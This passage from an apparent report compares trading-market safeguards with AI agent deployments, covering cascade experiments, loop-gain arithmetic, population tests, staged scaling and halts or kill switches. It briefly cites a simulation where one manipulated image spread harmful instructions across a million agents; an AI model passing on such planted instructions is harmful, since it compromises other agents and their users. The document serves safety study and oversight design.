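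For example, if an agent's probability of sharing a post is 0.1 after one account shares it, 0.2 after a second does and 0.4 after a third, the agent has a 57 percent chance of having shared it by the end. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of how behaviour spreads on networks. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the number of initial sharers needed for a post to spread widely.

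The theory uses the same arithmetic as the loop gain. If one more link to a sharing agent leads, on average, to *G*′ further such links, a small change in the agents' behaviour is multiplied by 1/(1 − *G*′). When *G*′ is close to one, a small error in measuring an agent can produce a large error in the prediction for the group.

The method worked only because the researchers measured the agent in every situation it would meet. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 accounts had shared, which is the same proportion, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Predictions based on an average over all numbers of accounts overestimated some cascades and underestimated others. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, they implied that a vanishingly small number of initial sharers would set off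 a large cascade, but the simulated agents needed 6 to 15 percent. On a sparse network, they failed to predict a cascade in which a post about gun rights reached more than half the agents.

Flint and colleagues had similar success with their word game. They measured how an agent chose in every possible state of its memory, then used those measurements to simulate large groups. The simulations closely matched groups of live models. Testing an agent with an empty memory had failed because it covered only one of the states the agent would reach.

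Separate tests can therefore predict a group if they establish the agent's whole rule, meaning what it does in response to anything the others might do. Replay tests the rule on one recorded day, and a fixed set of tasks tests it in a few hundred prepared situations. Measuring the whole rule is practical only for very simple agents. Baumann and Starnini describe the agreement as expected because their agents had no memory and made one yes-or-no decision. Even for these agents, asking 200 questions for each combination of *m* and *k* took more than two million questions per post. An agent that reads free text, uses tools and remembers last week can face far too many situations to test this way.

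### Markets and AI deployments compared

Trading programs affect one another almost entirely through orders, which contain little more than a price, a quantity and a direction. An order can't rewrite another firm's program. AI agents can also exchange instructions, files and arguments, so one agent can change what another is trying to do. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation of up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

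Low prices also help to limit a market's fall, because they give bargain hunters a reason to buy. An agent can't make a comparable profit by correcting a false statement or a song's inflated popularity. In the Music Lab, people's choices moved back towards the better songs over time, but Hashemi and colleagues found that groups of AI agents were less able to correct themselves.

In other ways, AI developers are better placed than trading firms. A trading firm can't get its rivals' code, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of its own model together. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the agents in use, so a test with copies could cover a large share of the encounters agents will have. That would make it more informative than the same test at a trading firm. Developers can often pay to use rival models as well. Hashemi and colleagues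 tested models from several companies, but each of their groups contained only one model, as did those of Flint and colleagues. These results provide little evidence about groups that mix models, which an open market would contain.

Customers also build different agents from the same model. One may have instructions to buy at a low price and another to sell at a high one. A developer that ran only identical assistants would miss most of the ways these agents could conflict.

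Investigators could reconstruct the Flash Crash account by account because they had the exchange's records. AI deployments have no equivalent. An agent may act on many websites, and their operators may not know that it is an agent. Hammond and colleagues suggest identifiers for agents, and Chiodo and Müller's register would serve a similar purpose. Without some record of this kind, investigators may be unable to tell that a harmful loop occurred, though neither measure would prevent one.

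### Remedies that carry over

Population tests, which run many agents together, carry over most easily. The music experiment is a good template. A developer can run the same agents once without contact and several times with it, then compare the groups with one another and with the independent result. Several runs with contact are needed because each of the music groups settled on some favourites, and only the differences between groups showed how arbitrary these were. The developer should also vary the agents' instructions and add rival models. The tests should include difficult conditions, such as sellers that run out of stock, because a calm market may never start the loop.

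Developers can also increase the number of agents in stages, much as trading firms start with pilot trades, but small groups can be misleading. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Google Gemini's strategies for sharing a common resource worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. Flint and colleagues found that the size at which a group's choice became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Developers therefore can't pick one safe size for every task.

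A tester can learn more by measuring how strongly the group amplifies a small disturbance at each stage. Suppose one agent makes an error that costs $100, and the other agents' reactions raise the total to $125. The multiplier is 1.25, so the loop gain is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2. The figures in the table are for agents that each add the same amount to the loop gain.

| Agents | Loop gain | Total cost of a $100 error |
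|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | $125 |
| 250 | 0.5 | $200 |
| 400 | 0.8 | $500 |
| 500 | 1.0 | no limit |

The cost rises by 50 cents for each agent added between the first two stages, so a developer that looked only at costs might expect $325 with 500 agents. Converting the costs to loop gains shows that the group would become unstable at that size. The loop gain may rise less evenly in real groups, so the developer would still have to measure each stage before starting the next. Several developers could also expand at once, each within its own limit, and together exceed the safe number of agents.

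For this reason, Hammond and colleagues think developers may need to coordinate their safety tests, though commercial secrecy could hinder this. They suggest that governments help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Shared tests are already technically feasible. In Magentic Marketplace, agents run as separate programs and connect to a central server over the internet, so companies could take part without handing over their models. As with a shared simulator for trading firms, it is harder to get companies to test the versions they actually sell. The published experiments used invented customers and covered only restaurants and building contractors, so a shared test would need many more settings.

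Common halts are the hardest trading safeguard to apply to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues propose enforced pauses, or a return to earlier strategies, when a system's behaviour passes a threshold, and they cite the trading halt of 2010 as a precedent. Price bands rely on a price, but agents that write code, book travel and answer email have no single number that reveals trouble in all of these activities. A marketplace can monitor its prices, order volumes and cancellations and pause trading on its own site, but a loop that runs through several sites could continue on the others.

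A developer that runs its model on its own servers has a more powerful switch, because it can stop every agent that depends on the model, wherever the agent is acting. It can't stop agents that use a copy of a model others have downloaded and run themselves. Using the switch could also cause harm, because a hospital or delivery company that relied on the agents would lose them all at once.

A paused share order waits in the book, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may have paid for a flight without booking the hotel, or changed only one of two records that have to match. Hammond and colleagues discuss tools for undoing agents' actions. A common halt would probably need these tools, along with a rule for which tasks an agent may finish before it stops.
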